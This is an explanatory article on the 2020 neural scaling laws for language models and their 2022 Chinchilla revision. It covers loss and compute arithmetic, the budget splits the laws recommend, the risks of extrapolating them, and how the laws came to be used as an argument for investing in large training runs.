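# The 2020 neural scaling laws and their 2022 revision as a case for investing in large language models

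## What a training run costs and what its loss measures

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computation used to train it. They are best known for their use in planning large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported work done largely at OpenAI, which showed that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as all three quantities grow. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022), a DeepMind study, corrected the first paper's advice. It found that the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. These two results are the 2020 law and its 2022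 revision, which is often called Chinchilla after the model that tested it.

The 2020 law made the results of very large training runs seem predictable, and people used it to argue for investing in them. Their argument has four premises: a developer can forecast a model's error before training it; the developer can work out how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data; lower error brings more ability; and that ability earns back the cost of the run. All four premises depend on the same measured quantity, the loss.

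### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls.

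If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses on them are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08. The average, 1.39, is its loss on the text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^1.39, or 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens has a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

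Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a drop in loss of only 0.1 nats cuts perplexity by about a tenth. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a perplexity of 20.5 for that model on the Penn Tree Bank, an old standard test text. The best earlier result without special training for the test was 35.8, which is 0.56 nats higher in loss.

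Comparing models by their loss is sound only when the loss is measured on the same text. Hoffmann and colleagues scored Chinchilla on many kinds of writing in bits per byte, a unit that removes the effect of how a tokenizer splits words. The model scored 0.337 on computer code and 0.859 on discussions from the website Hacker News, because code is more predictable.

Pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, consists of next-token prediction on a very large corpus. Developers follow it with post-training, which includes practice on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a compressed approximation of its data, and adds that reinforcement learning changes this description again. The laws of 2020 and 2022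 concern only pretraining. That limit matters more now because, according to *LLM Training Demystified* (2026), a practitioner's guide, a growing share of models' capability and commercial value comes from later stages. The research group Epoch AI finds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress sped up on most of its measures at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning. Models also began using more computation per answer in those months, so the timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

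### From parameters and tokens to dollars

Most of the arithmetic uses three variables. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens the model is trained on. C is the training compute, measured as the number of additions and multiplications, which are known as FLOPs (floating-point operations).

C follows from N and D. To make a prediction, the model runs a forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That is 2N operations. A backward pass then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and to get there it must also work out the response to each intermediate result inside the network. Each of those two jobs takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and over the whole run:

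C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out some of the computation, chiefly part of the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, estimates that attention usually takes under 10% of the total computation for the models of its day. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the formula's. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) still gives 6ND as the usual approximation of training compute. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on any one token. Google's T5 uses half of them, so the GPT-3 paper counts three operations per parameter per token instead of six.

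GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs

The paper's own table, with an unrounded 174.6 billion parameters, has 3.14 × 10²³.

The dollar cost also depends on the chip's peak speed, the utilisation (the share of that speed a real run achieves) and the price per hour. If an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run achieves 40% of that, both round assumptions, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. GPT-3's computation then takes about 219,000 chip-hours, or nine days on a thousand chips. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. The run would cost about $600,000 at the transaction price and $770,000 at the advertised price.

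This is what the computation would cost now, whereas OpenAI ran it in 2020 on older chips at the prices of the time. Under fixed assumptions the cost grows in proportion to C, so a run a thousand times larger would cost about $600 million. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost. A newer chip lowers it only if the chip's useful speed rises by a larger factor than its rental price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, so it must do about three and a half times as much useful work per hour as an H100 at $2.74 to break even. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) calls the C of the scaling laws "logical compute" because it is an abstract count of work, and the practical burden of doing that work depends on much else.

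The sum also leaves out everything spent before the final, successful run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that experiments now account for most of the cost of developing a model.

### Power laws and the floor under them

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For loss L and compute C, the simplest version is

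L = (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ is a constant and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log C₀ − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore plot loss and compute on log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis is a multiplication by ten. On ordinary axes the same relation is a curve that drops steeply and then seems to go flat, and it is hard to tell by eye from many other curves.

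Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million. A developer who could repeat GPT-3's computation for $600,000 would pay $6 million for a run with a loss 11% lower, and $60 million for one 11% below that. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, and that predictability made the law interesting to anyone planning a budget.

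No budget brings the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Many words could reasonably follow "she opened the letter and", and a perfect model would still have to spread its probability among them. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, wrote this into the formula as a constant:

L = E + (C₀ / C)^α

E is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the entropy, or built-in unpredictability, of the text. The second term is the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) divides the loss the same way and stresses that the entropy is a property of the data, not of the model. The entropy also depends on how much of the preceding text the model is given, since more context never makes the next token harder to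 predict on average.

The plot of total loss looks nearly straight while the reducible loss is large, but it levels off as the loss approaches the floor, E. Subtracting E makes the plot straight again. Henighan and colleagues could see the leveling in their results for images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, where models with a billion parameters had almost reached the floor. They could not see it for language, where even the largest models of 2020 gave no meaningful estimate of E. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a value of 1.69 nats per token for their own training text.

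Newer models may be close to the floor, by one estimate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte in one test setting. Kimi-K2-Base, which had the lowest loss among the public releases the paper considered, scored 0.638, or 7.5% above that floor. But the 0.593 is a forecast, made by extending the loss curves of released models beyond their last points.

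### Choosing N and D from small runs

The compute used for GPT-3 can train a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or one with 52.5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The two runs end at different losses, and the combination with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal. Developers can't afford to find it by training every combination. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it is "typically only feasible to train these large models once". When a filter bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, OpenAI kept the flawed run because another would have cost too much.

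A developer also cannot easily change the length of a run partway through. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, normally shrinks on a schedule that has to end when the run does. Hoffmann and colleagues found noticeably worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. The developer therefore has to choose D, as well as N, before the run starts.

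Small runs use little enough compute that developers can repeat them. If parameters and data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, and Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 at 34 million. Developers therefore train many small models, fit a curve to the losses and use it to choose N and D for the large one. They choose other settings in much the same way. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes rules for finding the best settings on a small model and converting them for a large one, because a full search at the larger size often requires too much compute.

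This procedure has two steps that are easy to confuse: fitting a curve to completed runs, and extrapolating it to a run far outside their range. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then projected the best model for 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the budget of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and about 190 times that of their largest trial. However well the curve fits the trials, the projection also assumes that the same relationship holds up to the larger budget, which theory does not yet guarantee. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism.

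The problem is clearest with the floor. The two invented curves below both start from a loss of 3.0. One has no floor and an exponent of 0.05. The other has a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15 on the reducible loss, roughly what the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues implies for compute.

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss with no floor, exponent 0.05 | Loss with a floor of 1.7, exponent 0.15 |
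|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

Over a thousandfold range, the curves stay within 0.06 of each other, a difference that a little measurement noise would hide. At the end of a millionfold range, they are 0.36 apart, and the first has fallen below the lowest value the second can reach. The exponents are also not comparable, because 0.05 and 0.15 here describe almost the same data.

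This happens in real experiments too. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate curves to independent sets of runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it, and the estimates of the floor varied widely between sets. They compare such a fit to drawing a straight line through points on log-log axes, where a slight error in the slope does no harm among the points but grows with distance from them.

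Extrapolation can still work. With GPT-3 and its smaller versions, OpenAI extended the 2020 trend by another factor of a hundred in compute, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports only small deviations from the predicted line, so the law passed a real test. But in the table above, a curve with a floor and a curve without one stay nearly the same well beyond a factor of a hundred.

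## The 2020 power laws and the budget split they recommended

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu found power laws in the errors of neural networks before Kaplan and colleagues did. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, and found a power law in all four. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. For language models the exponents were between 0.06 and 0.09, far below the 0.5 or 1 that theory predicted. Two quite different network designs for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, about 0.066. A better design lowered error at every data size but did not raise the exponent.

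The Baidu researchers already saw this as a guide to spending. They wrote that better designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany" and recommended more data and computation as a lower-risk complement. But when results for the larger language models drifted above the trend line, the researchers had to retune the learning rate and batch size to bring them back to the line or just above it.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put model size and data into a single formula. Its core is

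error = a / D^α + b / N^β + c

where c is a floor and the other letters are fitted constants. On a set of Wikipedia articles, they fitted the full formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the loss of the larger ones with an average error of 0.5%. They also showed how to solve the formula for the cheapest combination of model and data that reaches a given error. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, and their largest text had 100 million words.

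Kaplan and colleagues worked with a model 37 times that size and with 16 billion words. They also fitted a separate power law for training compute and used it to recommend how a developer should divide a growing budget.

### The experiments

OpenAI published the study by Kaplan and colleagues on 23 January 2020. The researchers trained their models on WebText2, a collection of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. It held 20.3 million documents, or 22.9 billion tokens, of which they kept 660 million for testing. Nearly all the models were Transformers, the attention-based design behind today's language models. Each model processed passages of 1,024 tokens.

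The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, a table of numbers that turns each token into a form the network can use. Models with few layers and models with many fell on one line when this table was excluded, but seemed to follow different trends when it was included. With the table excluded, the shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. An older design, the LSTM, matched the Transformer on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

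Most runs lasted 250,000 parameter updates, with a batch of 524,288 tokens per update. That makes 131 billion tokens, about six passes through the training text. The learning rate rose over the first 3,000 updates and then fell along a cosine curve to zero. To find the loss for a smaller budget, Kaplan and colleagues took the loss partway through these long runs instead of training a shorter run with its own learning rate schedule. Later critics of the study returned to this choice. To measure the effect of data, they trained one model design on subsets as small as 22 million tokens and ended each run when the loss on the test text stopped falling.

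"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text that the models had not trained on. The loss was higher there than on text like the training data, but the gap stayed roughly constant and both losses fell in parallel as the models grew. A developer could therefore hope that a gain on one body of text would carry over to others.

### Three laws and a joint formula

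Each of the three basic laws describes the loss when only one quantity holds the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The first formula applies to a model trained almost to its limit on ample data, and the second to a large model that stops training before its test loss starts to rise. The third assumes ample data and the best model size for the budget, with C measured in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). The large constants have no deep meaning, since each marks the point where the formula would give a loss of exactly 1 nat and would change with a different vocabulary. The trends held over six orders of magnitude in N and eight in C, but only a little over two in D.

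Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16% if data and training time are ample, and ten times the data cuts it by 20% if the model is large enough. Ten times the compute cuts it by only 11%, because the developer has to split the compute between a larger model and more data. The compute law gives a loss of 2.66 nats at 1 petaflop-day and 2.37 at 10.

To cover the case where model and data both hold the loss back, Kaplan and colleagues used a joint formula:

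L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

Fitting the formula to all the runs at once gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The formula reduces to the law for N when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the law for D when the model is unlimited, because the first term does. Many formulas have those two limits. Kaplan and colleagues chose this one mainly because it fitted the results, and partly because they expected the harm from too little data to shrink in proportion to 1/D, an argument they called speculative.

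The formula predicts how much a limited supply of text raises a model's loss. A model with a billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens should reach a loss of 2.37 nats, against 2.32 with unlimited data, a penalty of 2%. A model with ten billion parameters trained on the same text should reach 2.12 nats instead of 1.95, a penalty of 9%. The penalty comes from overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that make it worse at predicting unseen text. The penalty stays within the variation between repeated runs only if the data grows in proportion to N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times as much data.

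That already departed from the Baidu results. Hestness and colleagues had searched for the best model size at each dataset size and found that it grew roughly as D^0.7 in their word models, so a model ten times larger went with 27 times the data. Under the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, it would go with 5.5 times the data.

### How to divide a larger budget

The rule against overfitting does not settle how to spend a budget, because a developer may have plenty of text and too little compute to go through it. For that case Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss to model size and the number of updates, S:

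L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

with S_c at about 2,100 updates. The first term is the loss the model would reach after unlimited training, and the second is what it still has to gain. On a fixed budget, a bigger model lowers the first term but leaves compute for fewer updates, which raises the second. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

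0.077 × (first term) = 0.76 × (second term)

so the second term should be about a tenth of the first, whatever the budget. The most efficient run therefore ends while the loss is still some 10% above the level the model could eventually reach.

The split follows from the same condition. If the two terms keep a fixed proportion, each falls at the same rate as the total loss. N must then grow as L^(−1/0.077) and S as L^(−1/0.76). The best batch size also changes. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a critical size they waste compute, and the researchers found that this critical size grows as L^(−1/0.21). Compute is proportional to the product of model size, batch size and updates, so the exponents add:

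C ∝ L^−(1/0.077 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.76) ≈ L^−19

Inverting this gives L ∝ C^−0.052, close to the measured 0.050, and N ∝ C^0.68. The paper reports 0.71 by this route, with slightly different rounding. When Kaplan and colleagues instead picked out the best model at each budget directly, they got 0.73, and that became the headline figure. Since C is 6ND, data gets the remaining share:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

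Ten times the compute then calls for a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much data. The figures 5.5 and 1.8, which people often quote, correspond to exponents of 0.74 and 0.26. The paper's fitted constants turn the rule into actual sizes:

| Budget (petaflop-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 | 2.66 |
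| 10 | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 201 billion | 129 billion | 0.6 | 1.88 |

The budgets here are the paper's adjusted figures, which assume very small batches. A run at the critical batch size needs about twice as much compute.

Almost all the extra data goes into larger batches. By the same fits, the number of updates grows only as C^0.03, or 7% for ten times the compute. Updates have to happen one after another, but chips can share the work within a batch, so a developer with enough chips could in principle train a much larger model without taking much longer.

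Researchers at the time usually trained smaller models until the loss had nearly stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues compared their recipe with training a model until its loss is 2% above its final level, and calculated that their recipe would reach the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. They also found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, so someone planning a single run doesn't need a precise estimate of the best size. But the best size is also hard to measure, because the loss changes so little around it that a small bias in the measured losses can shift the estimate a long way.

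### Why larger models looked more sample-efficient

The advice to favor size over data is based on the observation that larger models reached any given loss with fewer tokens. The largest model in the study needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest to reach the same loss.

In the fitted formula, the second term doesn't depend on N. All models close the gap to their own limit at the same rate, but a large model has a lower limit and can stop while its gap is still wide. A small one has to close nearly all of its gap, and the last part takes longest. The formula gives these figures for two models, with updates counted as if the batches were very large:

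| Target loss | Updates, 100 million parameters | Updates, 1 billion parameters | Compute of the larger model relative to the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 17,800 | 3,700 | 2.1 |
| 2.90 | 45,100 | 4,600 | 1.0 |
| 2.85 | 117,000 | 5,200 | 0.4 |
| 2.80 | never reaches it | 6,000 | – |

Each update of the larger model takes ten times as much compute as an update of the smaller one. To reach a loss of 3.00, the larger model needs about a fifth as many updates, so it uses about twice as much compute in total. To reach 2.85, it needs less than a twentieth as many, so it uses less than half as much compute. The best model size therefore increases as the target loss falls.

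The size of the effect depends on the exponent for S and on the assumption that it is the same for every model. Kaplan and colleagues called their fits imperfect, and the fits were poor early in training, which is where the large models do well in the table. If the small models could have learned faster with better settings, the advantage of size would shrink. The researchers acknowledged in their caveats that short runs may tolerate a higher learning rate, and that they had not tried one on runs that stopped early.

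### Where the laws must collide

The researchers also acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of the laws, and that without one it is hard to know when to trust them. They had little confidence in their predictions of the critical batch size for losses far outside the range they had tested. They had not adjusted their safeguards against overfitting as models and datasets changed size, and they might have failed to tune some other important setting. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the equation, the training set-up and the optimization method can each alter the fitted law, and they discuss why studies disagree over the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Theory has made some progress since 2020. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to interference between features. A model has to represent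 many more features than its width allows, and the resulting interference adds an error proportional to 1/width.

The most serious problem was that the 2020 laws contradict each other at large enough compute budgets. The law for D gives the lowest loss any model can reach with a given amount of text. Under the recommended split, D grows so slowly that this limit falls only as about C^−0.025, while the compute law predicts that the loss falls as C^−0.050. On log-log axes these are straight lines, and the second is twice as steep, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them must be wrong.

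Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and calculating the crossing from their printed, rounded constants gives a figure nearer 100,000 petaflop-days. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the lowest possible loss.

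Henighan and colleagues, a group that included many of the same people, found the same conflict in models of small images later that year. Changing the exponent for model size by 5% moved the crossing point a long way. They offered a different, more modest explanation. As models grow, they get closer to learning everything they can from a single pass through the data, which is why large models look efficient. Once they reach that limit, further growth can't make them more efficient, and the compute curve has to bend to follow the data law. If so, they wrote, the best balance between model and data "may eventually change". On this reading, the advice to put most of a budget into model size applied only to training at smaller scales.

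### GPT-3 and the line

OpenAI ran the first large test within months, when it trained GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* plots their losses with those of six much smaller models, and the lowest losses stay close to the 2020 trend.

The slope is the most informative part of the result. Kaplan and colleagues had published two exponents for compute: 0.057, which came directly from their runs at a fixed batch size, and 0.050, which included a correction for batch size and which they recommended for predictions. The line that Henighan and colleagues give for the GPT-3 results has an exponent of 0.048. At GPT-3's compute of about 3,640 petaflop-days, that line gives a loss of 1.73 nats, while the corrected law of January 2020 gives 1.76 and the uncorrected one 1.61. The comparison of levels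 is loose, because GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text and on passages twice as long. Still, the corrected law's forecast held up well, while the uncorrected law predicted too low a loss.

GPT-3's text was also qualitatively better than that of its predecessor, GPT-2, and showed signs of concepts that the smaller model had not captured, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. The law was useful for raising money because its forecast had held and people could see the product improving.

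The same runs provided much less evidence about the split. The paper states that OpenAI followed the 2020 analysis in training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. Its version with about 3 billion parameters took roughly as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model with 355 million. But OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on the same number of tokens, and no two finished runs used the same compute, so it could not directly compare GPT-3 with, say, a model half as large trained on twice the text. A loss close to the line showed that the trend continued, but a different division of the budget might still have produced a lower line.

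GPT-3 did not fully follow the law that inspired it either. It was smaller and trained on more data than the 2020 fit recommends for its compute, which is roughly 300 to 450 billion parameters, depending on the batch-size correction, and at most about 150 billion tokens.

### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues asked whether the laws were peculiar to language. They trained Transformers on about 100 million web images at several resolutions, on about 100 hours of video, on images paired with captions, and on mathematics problems that a program generated. In each case the model predicted a sequence one piece at a time, as a language model does. Their fits for compute include these:

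| Kind of data | Floor (nats per token) | Exponent for compute | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 31% | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% | 0.69 |
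| Language | not estimated | 0.048 | 10% of the total loss | 0.73 |

The language row can't be compared with the others because its percentage refers to the whole loss, including the floor. Among the image rows, the loss fell more slowly for larger images.

The image models also gave an early hint that removing the last bit of reducible loss can make a model more useful, at least for recognizing objects. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate 32 × 32 images and trained them further to name the object in a picture. The error in naming objects kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had begun to level off.

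Mathematics was a harder test, since each problem has a definite answer and some test problems were more difficult than any in training. Larger models did better on these harder problems, but only because they had a lower loss on the training problems. Two models of different sizes with the same training loss performed about equally well on them. The researchers got a smooth curve for mathematics only after leaving out two types of problem that would have dominated the trend. On both types, the larger models had a worse loss than some smaller ones, although they got more answers right.

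Henighan and colleagues were most surprised by the last column of the table, which shows that the best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate for every kind of data, with an exponent of around 0.7. They concluded that larger budgets should go mostly into larger models. The agreement is weaker support for the 2020 split than it looks, because much the same team used the same architecture and similar methods throughout, so a bias in the method could have appeared in every row. They had also skipped the batch-size correction, which would have taken many more experiments. They cautioned that they had not yet trained models in the range, reached as budgets grow, where the rule calls for far fewer tokens than parameters.

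## How a fitted curve became a reason to spend

GPT-3's loss fell close to a line that OpenAI's researchers had published four months earlier. By itself that was a result about predicting text, and it takes several more steps to turn it into a reason for spending very large sums. Written out in full, the investment argument for a larger training run has four premises:

1. A developer can forecast the loss of a larger run from small runs.
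2. The developer knows how to divide the budget between parameters and tokens.
3. A lower loss brings useful ability.
4. That ability earns more than it cost.

The 2020 law directly supports the first premise. It also seemed to support the second until 2022, when DeepMind overturned its advice on how to divide a compute budget. It has no bearing on the other two, because Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict text and collected no data on useful work, customers or prices.

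Being wrong about some premises also costs a developer far more than being wrong about others. If it divides the budget badly, it still gets a better model than before, though a worse one than the same money could have bought. But if it is wrong about the third or fourth premise, it may get exactly the test loss that the curve predicted and earn nothing from the model.

### What a known loss is worth

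Suppose an investor wants to know what the next model will be worth, but knows only exactly what its loss will be. The current model has a loss of 2.37 nats per token and the next one will have 2.11. Under the 2020 law, that 11% reduction takes ten times the compute.

In text compression, the loss determines the quality of the product exactly, so the value of a lower loss can be calculated in dollars. A program can compress text by giving short codes to the tokens to which a model assigns a high probability. The average code length in bits per token is the loss divided by ln 2, which is 3.42 for the current model and 3.04 for the next. A company that spends $10 million a year storing text compressed with the current model would save $1.1 million a year by switching to the next, minus the cost of running the model. However, few people would build a very large language model to sell compression.

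The investor can also estimate what it would cost someone else to match the model. Anyone with the published law and enough chips can reach a loss of 2.11 nats with about the same compute, so a buyer has little reason to pay much more than the cost of that compute for the model itself. This sets a rough ceiling on the price but doesn't show that anyone would buy the model below it. Competitors can also make the same forecast, which weakens it as a business case. If several of them act on it, they end up competing to sell similar models.

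A model's loss does not show how well it will perform any specific task. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues collected examples of abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On the trend that Henighan and colleagues gave for GPT-3, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 12%. An investor who knew only those two losses could not have predicted the rise from 8% to 80%, or known that larger proportional increases in size before it had barely improved accuracy.

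The other examples follow the same pattern. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A family of Google models that write computer programs solved 6% of the test problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on that task can change quickly while average performance changes smoothly. They compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day's conditions.

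The comparison also suggests how someone could invest anyway. A company that sells access to a general model can't know which search queries will improve, or which applications built on the model will fail, but it earns money from all of them together. Similarly, an insurer doesn't need to know which house will burn down. A start-up that needs one particular ability for its one product can't spread its risk this way. Pooling many uses helps only if ability rises, on average, as loss falls, which is the third premise.

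### The people who made the case

Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Dario Amodei, who worked on the 2020 law, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic by 2022 and helped write the Anthropic paper. They and their co-authors argue that scaling laws "de-risk" large models: "a predictable amount can be invested for a relatively predictable return". They contrast this with speculative research, which needs an open-ended amount of money for an uncertain return, and suggest that predictability may help people justify the spending inside large institutions. They also say the law helps developers in their everyday work to estimate the cost of reaching a target loss, check whether a new method still helps at larger sizes, and notice a bug when a bigger model fails to beat a smaller one.

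According to Ganguli and colleagues, a developer can calculate the return if something economically valuable turns out to improve smoothly with the loss. Later retellings tend to drop this condition, but it means that the third premise needs checking for each use. Ganguli and colleagues also warn that harmful behavior can grow along with ability. In their models, the toxicity of the generated text rose smoothly with size, and a company that sells such a model also has to pay to deal with that toxicity.

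"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" estimated how large a language model would have to be to match specialized systems at predicting film ratings. It tested models of increasing size on a standard collection of a million ratings from about 6,000 users. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation and some of the person's earlier ratings, and the models had no special training for the task. The error on a five-point scale fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialized systems of the time reached 0.82. Extending the trend implied that reaching 0.82 would take a model with 800 trillion parameters, about 15,000 times as many as the largest model tested.

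Training such a model on no more text than GPT-3 used would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. At the rental price that puts GPT-3's computation at $600,000, this would cost about $2.7 billion and produce a system no better than existing ones. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that nobody was likely to sell recommendations this way for several years, and that it might not be worth the cost even then. They added that a trend for models trained specifically on film ratings might have justified the expense. So the method can give an investor a reason not to spend, which is a point in its favor. But the curve behind this conclusion related model size to rating error, and the researchers had to measure it for this one task because they could not have derived it from the loss.

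Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, made a bolder version of the argument in *Three Observations*. He wrote that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that developers can apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and keep getting gains. He added that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows super-exponentially, so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

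In his first observation, Altman replaces loss, which anyone can measure, with intelligence, which has no agreed scale, and so takes the third premise for granted. His observation about value is a very strong form of the fourth premise, and he does not derive it from data. AI for Less Suffering, a website that records claims about AI and the kind of evidence behind each, classes it as an expert's estimate. Altman also had an obvious interest in the conclusion, because OpenAI needed investors.

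Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the argument's appeal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025. He recalled that researchers used to tinker until they got interesting results. Then came "scaling laws, GPT-3, and suddenly everyone realized we should scale". Companies love scaling, he said, because it offers "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He added that research is much harder to fund, because a manager can only tell researchers to go away and come up with something.

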